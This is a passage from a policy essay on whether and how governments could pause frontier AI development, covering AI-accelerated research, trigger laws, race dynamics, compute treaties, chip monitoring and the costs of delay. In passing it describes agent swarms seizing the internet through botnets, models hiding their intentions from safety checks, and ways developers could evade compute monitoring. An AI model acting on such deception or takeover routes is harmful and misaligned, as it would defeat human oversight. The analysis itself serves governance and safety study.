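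Recursive self-improvement makes this problem worse. If engineers use an unreleased model to build its successor, work on the successor may be well under way before outsiders hear about the first model. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose the goals, but if AI systems took over that work too, Anthropic expects the pace of development would depend on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods. The dangerous step could then happen inside a company, with no product launch or public incident to warn a government.

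### Whether progress is speeding up

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. In a system card from the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, with much of the increase due to AI. These findings are compatible, because AI could account for much of a doubling without causing a doubling by itself. Together they support the claim that progress has sped up, but not the stronger claim that AI has already become its main cause.

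If AI progress becomes twice as fast, a government has half as long to respond before models reach a given level of capability. With a doubling time of four months, the tasks that models can complete become 23 times longer in 18 months. With a doubling time of two months, that growth takes nine months.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that people still contribute a lot. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

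Other bottlenecks could slow AI progress. Anthropic's staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and a shortage of chips or electricity could limit the next generation of models. The company considers a stall unlikely because no ability it measures has levelled off yet. Some harms also take time to carry out after a model becomes capable of assisting with them. A person who gets instructions for making a pathogen still has to make it, which gives a government more time to act. A government would have much less time to respond to a model that can attack computers by itself.

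### Why a warning may not lead to action

Supporters of waiting expect smaller incidents to come before a catastrophe, and several occurred in 2026. But a government may still do nothing after one. Amodei observes that the Hugging Face breach is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. It is also easy to treat as one company's mistake, although other companies had similar but less serious incidents. Once the company has fixed the flaw, legislators may see less reason to act, even if the next model could do far more damage with a similar fault.

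He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, so this is best read as an informed fear. But if he is right, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027. If a bill had been introduced the day he published his essay and had moved as quickly as SB 53, it would have taken effect in September 2027.

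Steady exponential growth also makes early warnings look minor. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, then a year before it reaches a dangerous level, it is only an eighth of that level. An official who judges the technology by what it can do today will see little reason for alarm. *Radical Optionality* gives two examples of this mistake. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 because it was less common than flu. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

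Even legislators who take a warning seriously may be slow. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced it on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Four months later, the bill was still in committee. In the Fable case, by contrast, officials had a power they could use immediately. They could also present the danger as a threat from foreign intelligence services, which governments already treat as urgent, but officials may have neither advantage when the next warning comes.

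### Laws with built-in triggers

A law passed in advance with a built-in trigger would deal with part of this problem. For example, if a licensed tester found that a model could break into well-protected systems without help, the law could require its developer to stop using it until an agency had approved its safeguards. Legislators would have the political argument before any company had a finished product at stake. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, and a trigger law would have to specify the same things.

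Such a law would shorten the response by removing the wait for legal authority and most of the wait for a decision. Suppose a company takes a week to detect a danger, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face breach, reports it within California's usual limit of 15 days, and stops the model three days later. The response would take 25 days. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by about 15% in that time.

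The trigger has to be something that testers can still measure when it matters. If a legislature had chosen a METR time horizon of 40 hours, nobody could reliably say whether a model had reached it, because METR's tasks become unreliable above 16 hours. METR also takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it skips some models. A trigger based on incidents is easier to verify, but it may come too late if the first serious incident is also the catastrophe. A legislature could use both kinds of trigger and let an agency update the tests, but *Radical Optionality* notes that the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can give agencies. Lawyers might therefore challenge the trigger just when officials needed it.

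A rough calculation shows how much these differences affect *q*. Nobody knows how long the window will be. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that all lengths up to a maximum of either 24 or 6 months are equally likely, and that the government always acts on a warning.

| Route | Response time | *q* if the window is at most 24 months | *q* if the window is at most 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
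| Trigger law already in force | 25 days | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Order under existing powers, after an 84-day delay in reporting | 87 days | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| New law, after the same delay | about 22 months | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first example of the decision model, waiting was the better choice if *q* was above about 0.40. Both of the faster routes have a *q* above that threshold, and a new law has one far below it. But if the government acted on only half the warnings it received, *q* for an emergency order would fall to 0.44 with the longer window, making waiting barely worthwhile, and to 0.26 with the shorter one, making it a mistake. This hesitation would affect a trigger law less, provided that officials can't decline to apply it.

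## Whether a pause could be enforced

The main practical objection to a pause is that a law with a built-in trigger can stop one country's companies but not their foreign competitors. On 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons, of which only the first bears on whether anyone could enforce a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

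In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads the first reason as an objection to a pause by the United States alone. Even in that case, Amodei doesn't think competition with China rules out slowing down. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

Anthropic itself sounded less certain in June 2026. It argued that everyone would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). The blogger found this convenient for a company whose revenue would continue during a pause. Anthropic also said it would spend the following months working out with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could function, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start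 improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

### The race as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and *T* is a country's payoff if it races while the other pauses. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, *T* |
| A races | *T*, 0 | 2, 2 |

If *T* is 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 from a joint pause. Promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking them.

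If *T* is 3, the countries are in an assurance game. A now prefers to pause if B pauses, and races only if it fears that B will race. If A thinks B will pause with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 4*r* from pausing and 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*) from racing. Pausing is better when *r* is above two-thirds, so each country needs good evidence that the other will pause, but neither has to change what it wants.

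The value of *T* depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government will see much to gain from building superintelligence first if it expects to control it, but not if it expects to lose control. US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether he would support a pause because China might not join it, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). A player in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would have this worry, so it doesn't show which game applies.

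Verification helps in both games. Suppose a country that races alone loses 2 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of being caught is above 50%, its expected payoff falls from 5 to below 4, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. In the assurance game, early detection lets an honest country resume before it falls far behind. If that raises the payoff from pausing alone from 0 to 1, each side needs to be only 50% confident that the other will pause, instead of 67%.

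### Companies that do not want to stop

Both games assume everyone prefers a joint pause to a race. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks this is untrue of many AI developers. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, he said many of them don't believe in the risks and some may not care. He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious researchers. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the field. A developer that prefers racing to a joint pause won't stop just because it trusts its rivals to stop.

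Karnofsky's argument also defends his employer, in which he has a large financial stake through his wife. Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which is some evidence against the argument, though endorsements are easy to give. More importantly, it is an argument against relying on voluntary restraint. Karnofsky said in the same interview that reducing the risk to a low level would require government policy, with everyone following the same rules. A government can order an unwilling company to stop, as the Fable case showed. His argument is harder to answer when the unwilling party is another government.

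In *We're Not Ready*, an essay from 2023, he had written that if everyone shared his views, regulation would impose a global pause on more capable models, on the hardware for training them and on the most important improvements to algorithms. He was less sure about a partial pause, because researchers might move to countries without one, and weak enforcement might stop cautious developers while others continued. But he thought a US law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy, the next administration was likely to overturn it, and it did not cover chips or algorithms.

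### Coordinated pausing

A pause could begin with the companies. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme that starts when one developer finds a dangerous capability. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
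3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

There are four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the companies:

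| Version | What makes companies pause | Who tells the other developers | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody in particular, because test results are public | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | The developers together |
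| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A law | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest version to achieve and the least desirable. They think a mutual auditor offers the best balance for the near term, and that the law should eventually require companies to pause.

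An agreement between competitors to stop making a product may be illegal. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest several ways to reduce the legal risk. Companies could make their commitments without discussing them with each other. An auditor could pass on news of a failed test so that competitors don't communicate directly. Companies could also avoid retaliating against those that don't take part. A legal duty to pause would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a regulator instead of making a deal with one another.

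A contract also may not stop a company from continuing, because in many countries a court is unlikely to force it to pause and will usually just make it pay for breaking the agreement. A company with a very profitable model might choose to pay, so the penalty would have to be large and tied to revenue. Companies could also abuse the scheme. The leading company might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up.

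Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, once OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical cyber abilities, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on any similar models of their own. Somebody would have had to decide which models were similar, but Alaga and Schuett leave that definition to later research, along with the level of danger that should trigger a pause.

### How long one country could pause

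A pause that covered every American company would still leave out the Chinese ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US pause. Freedom Bunker reported a similar estimate from Amodei, that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

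Developers that publish their models' weights may be even closer to the frontier on particular tasks. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, could write the exploit code that led to the Fable order, so an American pause could not have kept anyone from getting that ability.

But catching up with a stationary frontier is easier than pushing it forward, which Mowshowitz thinks China is much further from being able to do. The distribution of chips supports his view. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 5.5%, to China. The true share may be higher because some chips have no known owner, and the count doesn't show how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

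In 2023 Alaga and Schuett called the worry about China overblown for three reasons. They argued that American pauses would be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, that export controls limited China's access to chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors have since disproved the third reason. The first still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but not for one of a year.

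### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty is a detailed attempt to show how countries could enforce a long pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
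- Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- The coalition tracks new chips from the factory and searches for existing ones.
- Members prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify.

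The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or refused to join, and could then take stronger action to disrupt its AI projects. People could keep using existing models, but the limit on training would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The treaty might last for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that a shorter pause might not give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They expect the political will to follow if leaders come to share their view of the danger. In terms of the game, they are trying to lower *T*.

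One objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers to track researchers and inspect computers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but think a race to superintelligence could leave as few as one to ten people in control of the technology. Another objection is that the chips would still exist, so a country that left the treaty could quickly start a large training run. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because destroying the chips would also end the use of today's AI.

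In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a less restrictive system modelled on the regulation of nuclear energy. An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips. Governments would then have a reason to join even if they weren't worried about superintelligence. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

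### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls 3-fold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today:

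| Annual fall | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10<sup>24</sup> is enough | Time until 10<sup>22</sup> is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year. If a law banned training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer could legally build a model as capable as today's 10<sup>25</sup>-operation model in about two years at the slowest rate. The problem is worse under the FRONTIER Act, because officials could raise its threshold but not lower it.

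Lowering the threshold each year would keep up with progress, but enforcement would then have to cover ever smaller groups of chips. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That makes the draft treaty's limit look safe, but after two years of 3-fold annual progress the same chips could train an equally capable model in about five months, and after four years in less than three weeks.

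Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. An invention like that could make a threshold obsolete before officials had time to change it.

### Finding and watching the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, preventing the misuse of chips in monitored facilities, and finding hidden ones. New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Belfield notes that each of the goods on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

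Once inspectors know where a facility is, they can also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. But neither country will trust monitoring equipment made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that taps a facility's network cables and processes the traffic for later checks in a way that both sides can trust. The device is still a schematic design. If other methods fail, inspectors can confirm that the chips have no power, but then nobody can use them for anything.

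Site inspections need no new technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest level of auditing it describes, which nobody can yet carry out, combines short-notice inspections, laboratory tests of sample chips and continuous checks for deception.

Computing power rented from cloud companies needs its own checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers use their logs and bills to calculate how much computing each customer has used, and report it twice a year. A customer could avoid detection by dividing its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. A large training run could also start and finish between reports, since 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations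 in 23 days.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Using public sources, Epoch AI found the data centres for only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Intelligence agencies could do better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no secret information.

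Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit is about 600 times smaller. A hidden site just too small for satellites to spot reliably could train a forbidden model in a few days, so the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and inspections to find such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

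Even a good search could fail for two further reasons. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres, and that developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to watch for unusual data transfers, but a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

### Restricting research

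If better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computation needed, a long pause has to slow the research that produces them. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research for any pause longer than a few months. Such limits are harder to verify than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, too few to detect reliably.

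Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 measures, several with precedents elsewhere. A treaty body could reward whistleblowers, as American financial regulators do, and station permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. It could also interview researchers and use AI to screen companies' code for forbidden work.

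Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10%, a tenfold fall in the computation needed would take 21 years instead of two. The guess is speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. AI systems that could do it would be much harder to find than human researchers, because anyone can copy them and smaller ones can run on ordinary computers.

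### Why waiting makes enforcement harder

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that governments may lose the ability to enforce a pause before they decide they want one. They could still fix some problems later, such as a rival's refusal of inspections. But they can't make researchers forget a more efficient algorithm, and they would struggle to collect chips that had spread around the world. Since nobody knows when a pause will become unenforceable, he wants governments to start preserving the option now. Slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as stopping it, so much of this preparation would also help a government that wanted only Amodei's speed limit and needed to verify that other countries were observing one too.

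A pause would be hardest to enforce once a developer had trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Before then, enforcement means preventing a training run that may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country that deleted every copy of the dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had done so.

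## Whether a pause would reduce the risk

Even a pause that everyone obeyed would be worthwhile only if its safety benefits outweighed its harms. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum six months after the open letter that called for a pause, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely and that a partial one would help the least careful developers. One critic replied that supporters wanted a stopgap until countries agreed on stronger international rules, but Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't bring about that agreement.

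Much of this debate is about which kind of pause people mean. A six-month stop by one country and a worldwide halt lasting decades have different downsides, and most of the objections below apply much more to one than to the other.

### A jump when the pause ends

An overhang is computing power or ideas that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Belrose expected governments to stop the training of large models but not the development of chips, which have many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years, so AI systems would become at least 16 times faster over a ten-year pause. Developers could use the whole speedup at once when the pause ended.

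The size of the jump depends mainly on whether companies keep investing in chips. Suppose the computing power in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold each year, and governments stop all such runs for two years. The last column adds the effect of better algorithms, assuming researchers keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year.

| Chip investment during the pause | Computing power of the first run afterwards | Normal growth released at once | Combined with better algorithms |
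|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 16 times | 24 months | 144 times |
| Slows, so that computing power only doubles each year | 4 times | 12 months | 36 times |
| Stops growing, so that only the chips improve | 1.7 times | 5 months | 16 times |

Even in the first row, developers end up no further ahead than they would have been without a pause. People get two years to prepare, but they have no experience with the models in between and so haven't learned from those models' smaller failures. In the last row, most of the delay in computing power is permanent, though better algorithms would still produce a considerable jump.

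Investment in chips may or may not continue during a pause. A company that can't train a larger model has less reason to buy chips, but it still needs them to serve customers. In a podcast interview summarised by Reed, the guest argues that a pause need not halt economic growth, because society could spend years learning to use existing models better. If that is right, demand for chips would stay high, so a pause that did little economic damage would leave a larger overhang.

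Slower investment could also delay AI without a ban on training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds in its model that METR's time horizon would grow half as fast if computing power grew half as fast. In one scenario, based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, an AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up progress by improving their own software, which is the development people now worry about most.

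A government could reduce the jump by lifting the pause in stages. If it let the largest training run double every three months, a 16-fold increase would take a year. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage an orderly exit, and pointed out that the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both pause. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After both have complied for 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader has less time to notice and respond if the follower cheats.

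*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a jump in capability after a pause can make the pause safer. In its model, people face a continuing danger from the most capable AI system at any time, plus a further danger from each step up in capability. After a pause, a laboratory has more computing power and passes through the later levels faster, so people are exposed to each of them for less time. This reduction in exposure outweighs the extra time spent at the current level if the pause starts before month 12.8 of the modelled period, but a later pause raises the risk. The result assumes that taking a step faster doesn't increase the total danger of that step, while people who worry about overhang believe that it does.

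### Safety research without new models

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Researchers learn by watching models misbehave and testing corrections. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already control fairly well. She expected a pause to bring back the conditions before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied mostly on theory, with results she considered poor.

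One commenter replied that the failure of the early theories doesn't show that experiments on current models will succeed. Both approaches could fail on a system much more capable than people. The guest in Reed's summary similarly argues that researchers can experiment only on systems that fall short of superintelligence, and he wants theory to cover the remaining gap. Researchers can also keep using every existing model during a pause in training. During its 11-day stop in September 2026, OpenAI found serious security flaws using models it had already trained.

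If new models do make safety research more productive, the best time for a pause is late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses this idea to model when to launch the most advanced AI. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the risk, assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slows as they run out of easy problems. In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. A risk of 20% would then fall to about 14% in the first four months and 10.5% a year later, but only to 8% after five more years. These rates are assumptions, but they explain why he favours a short pause between building such a system and releasing it widely.

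### The careful stop and the careless continue

If only some developers pause, the others gain ground. Belrose expected the researchers least worried about safety to take remote jobs with foreign laboratories. Other developers would carry on illegally on computers rented abroad, and law-abiding companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

Whether this makes a partial pause harmful depends on how much the pause lowers the careful developer's chance of finishing first. Suppose that two companies are racing to build superintelligence. The careful one has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 15% for its rival's. The total risk is 8%. If the careful company pauses and halves its own risk to 2.5%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 60%, the total risk falls to 7.5%. If its chance falls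 to 40%, the total risk rises to 10%. In this example, a pause reduces the total risk as long as the careful company's chance of finishing first stays above 56%.

This favours short pauses by a company that is ahead. Bostrom finds these relatively attractive because they require no new regulator and end on their own when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead. A longer pause would have to bind competitors too, and the main objection to that is that it might not be enforceable.

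### Benefits that would come later

If AI would cure diseases or make people richer, a pause would delay those benefits. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Jones models a society deciding how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. A summary, *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress*, gives his best-known example, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk. People might then accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 50-fold increase in income over 40 years.

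A short calculation reproduces these figures. Suppose a year of life is worth *v* times what a person consumes in that year. Using the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile while *v* is below 10. If *v* starts at 6 and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, *v* rises by 0.1 each year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then income is about 55 times higher (*e*<sup>4</sup>), and the accumulated risk is 33% (1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>).

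Whether a society should tolerate a large or a small risk of extinction can depend on how much people benefit from becoming richer. If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much to well-being as the one before, *v* reaches 10 after four and a half years, when income is 1.6 times higher and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

In Jones's model, according to Bostrom's summary, society should accept a much greater risk if AI also has medical benefits that reduce mortality. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for safety progress during a pause. His first calculation missed some cases in which pausing was the best choice, and he published a correction in August 2025.

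Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

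His more useful model lets people wait while the technology becomes safer. The best delay in years is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

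| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety progress can be a reason to launch at once, because waiting gains so little, but this depends on how much people value future years and how good life would be after the launch. In the basic model, if the initial risk is 50% and safety never improves, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

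The model probably also overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. With the lower death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, so the best delay within his framework is somewhere between the two.

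At the current rate, about 31 million people die every six months. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a six-month pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations, as Bostrom deliberately does in his 2026 paper. In 2003 he showed that very long delays can be justified if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the 2026 paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy.

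These calculations also concern superintelligence, and a pause at today's frontier would still let doctors and biologists use existing models. A government could exempt specialised medical systems. Bostrom adds that if ordinary research or narrower AI produced an effective treatment for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer.

### The power needed to enforce it

Belrose feared that a worldwide pause would need something like a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion after her essay, she guessed that an effective pause would have a 30–40% chance of leading to tyranny, and put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. By those estimates, a pause would create a much larger risk than the one it was meant to prevent. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 20%, or that inspections under an ordinary treaty would be enough,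 would reach the opposite conclusion.

Her critics pointed to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have mostly contained through treaties and inspections without creating a world government. But inspectors can look for large facilities that process uranium, whereas training AI keeps getting cheaper. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher who writes about enforcement), whose essay Belrose recommends, thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. A ban that had to reach every group able to spend that much would need very intrusive surveillance. One participant replied that governments could also restrict chip development and AI research to keep training from becoming so cheap.

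A pause of a few months requires far less power, since inspectors would mainly need to watch a small number of very large data centres. But Bostrom warns that if a pause exempts national security, AI work may move from companies to the military, where the public knows less about it and officials could more easily use it to seize power.

### Whether a pause would ever end

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose an open-ended legal restriction that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought this could happen if a legislature passed an outright ban, governments kept extending a temporary pause, or regulators set rules too strict for anyone to meet. He doubted that developers required to prove a new model safe could do so within decades, because a model might hide its intentions.

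He divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that hardened into bans. In the first group he put recombinant DNA research in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014. The second included nuclear tests above ground, human cloning and the inherited modification of human genes. He also cited Germany's nuclear power moratorium of 2011, which was supposed to last three months. The history of these cases is less tidy than the division suggests:

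| Moratorium | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria | About 7 months | Research resumed under containment rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories | 38 months | Officials began reviewing risky projects before funding them |
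| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Public fear of radioactive fallout | Almost 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The Fukushima accident | 3 months | A new law closed the last reactors by 2023 |

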